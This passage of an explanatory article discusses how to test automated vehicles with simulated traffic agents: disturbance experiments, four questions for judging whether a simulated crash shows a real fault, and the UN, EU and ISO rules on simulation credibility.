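2. Make it brake for two seconds at 1, 2 or 3 m/s², drift towards a lane line, or hesitate at a junction.
3. Run the same scene without the disturbance, using the same random numbers.
4. Record which agents change their driving, when they start and how strongly they respond.
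5. Compare the responses with those of recorded drivers who faced a similar disturbance in another scene.

Suppose an agent is following the vehicle being tested, with both travelling at 20 m/s and a gap of 20 metres between them. The vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds and then holds its speed. An agent that doesn't respond will hit it 4.3 seconds after the braking starts. An agent that always responds within a tenth of a second avoids the crash but reacts faster than people can. Agents should brake harder for larger disturbances, and those that can't see the vehicle shouldn't respond unless another car passes the disturbance on to them.

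The comparison in the last step has a weakness because real drivers usually brake for a reason that the driver behind can also see, such as a red light or a queue, and that driver may already be slowing down. An automated vehicle that brakes with an empty road ahead gives no such warning. The tester should look for recorded cases of braking with no visible reason, and treat results as untested when the disturbance is larger than any in the recordings.

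### Four questions about a crash

Once the simulation has produced a crash, the tester can go through four questions in order.

1. **Did the agent do what the tester asked?** If the request was for a cut-in with a one-second gap and the agent drove into the vehicle's side, the crash says nothing about late cut-ins. It may still expose a fault, but the tester should judge it as an unrequested event.

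2. **Was the behaviour plausible given the request?** The tester compares the agent with people who did the same thing, using only the time before the vehicle under test could have influenced it. The other agents need checking too, in case several of them acted together as no group of drivers would. Recordings of close calls can help where the usual logs have too few. A European Commission presentation from October 2026, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, uses a driving dataset called SHRP2 with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes.

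3. **Could a competent driver have avoided it?** The tester replaces the vehicle under test with a model of a skilled driver, such as the benchmark in UN Regulation 157, and repeats the scene. The agent should first replay its actions exactly and then react freely, because a replayed car may cause a crash that a reacting one would avoid. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* builds a similar check into training: a "teacher" earns reward for attacks that make the "student" crash but that the teacher itself can survive. The paper also warns that a teacher in control of every car can coordinate the attack with the escape. The skilled-driver model must therefore not know what is coming. The existence of some path that avoids the crash is weaker evidence, since a driver may have no way of finding it in time.

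4. **Does it happen again under milder requests?** The tester increases the gap in steps, say from one second to one and a half and then two, and runs each step many times. A crash that persists at two seconds is stronger evidence of a fault, because many more people drive that way and the agent is less likely to be out of distribution.

The questions might give the following result for the 40 crashes in the earlier example. All 40 agents cut in as requested, but 20 do so in a way no human would. The skilled driver also crashes in 8 of the remaining 20 scenes, which leaves 12 avoidable crashes. Nine of these recur with a two-second gap, so engineers should start with those. The other three may also be real faults, but the evidence for them depends on a few human examples.

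The crash rate should include all 20 plausible crashes, even the 8 that the skilled driver couldn't avoid. Those 8 are also worth examining, because a vehicle might have reduced their severity, or avoided the danger by slowing down earlier.

### What regulators require

The new UN rules on automated driving are not yet fully in force. UN Regulation 185 is for parties to a 1958 agreement on recognising each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for parties to a separate 1998 agreement, which include the United States. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so adoption is expected at the end of January 2027. The US road safety agency NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start bringing Regulation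 26 into its own law but can decline if it gives its reasons.

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both versions of the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict test methods with pass marks. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Neither version sets a simple simulation exam. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that their benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver".

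Simulation counts as evidence only if the manufacturer shows that its tools are credible. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft required manufacturers to document the tools' scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate numerical errors, and explain differences between simulated and real results. It required quality in proportion to the risk rather than a fixed level of accuracy. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and so benefits from such requirements.

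These duties could cover the behaviour of simulated drivers, since a traffic model is both an assumption and a source of uncertainty. But NHTSA's outline of the draft has no separate item for this behaviour, and London lists only weather and lighting, objects and their materials, and sensors as components to validate. A simulator could do well on all of these while its cars merge in ways no human driver would. A manufacturer that relies on steered agents should therefore document their behaviour, including the range of requests, the number of human drivers behind each comparison and the source of any frequencies used as weights.

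*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets binding EU rules for certain fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles on fixed routes. It defines two terms that match the two uses of a test. "Unreasonable risk" means a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service, so testing for it requires estimating a rate. "Operational safety" covers hazards from reasonably foreseeable errors by other road users, so testing it requires searching for faults with plausible agents. The regulation's critical scenarios include conditions with an exceptionally low probability, so a failure can't be dismissed only because it is rare. The regulation also includes a cut-in scenario and a part on the credibility of virtual tools. The European Commission amended it in March 2026.

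ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, describes how to evaluate automated driving systems using test scenarios. It helps manufacturers choose which situations to test, but even if a scenario fixes the speed and gap of a cut-in, a learned agent can still behave strangely before and after it.

Regulators may add more detail. A guidance document for the UN rules, dated 13 November 2026, covers test environments and safety cases. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an earlier draft included simulation credibility but added no new obligations. The European Commission has also listed credibility and testing issues that the first versions left open, to be taken up in a second phase of work planned to run until at least 2028. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on an update to its voluntary guidance. The update may include a chapter on advanced testing methods.
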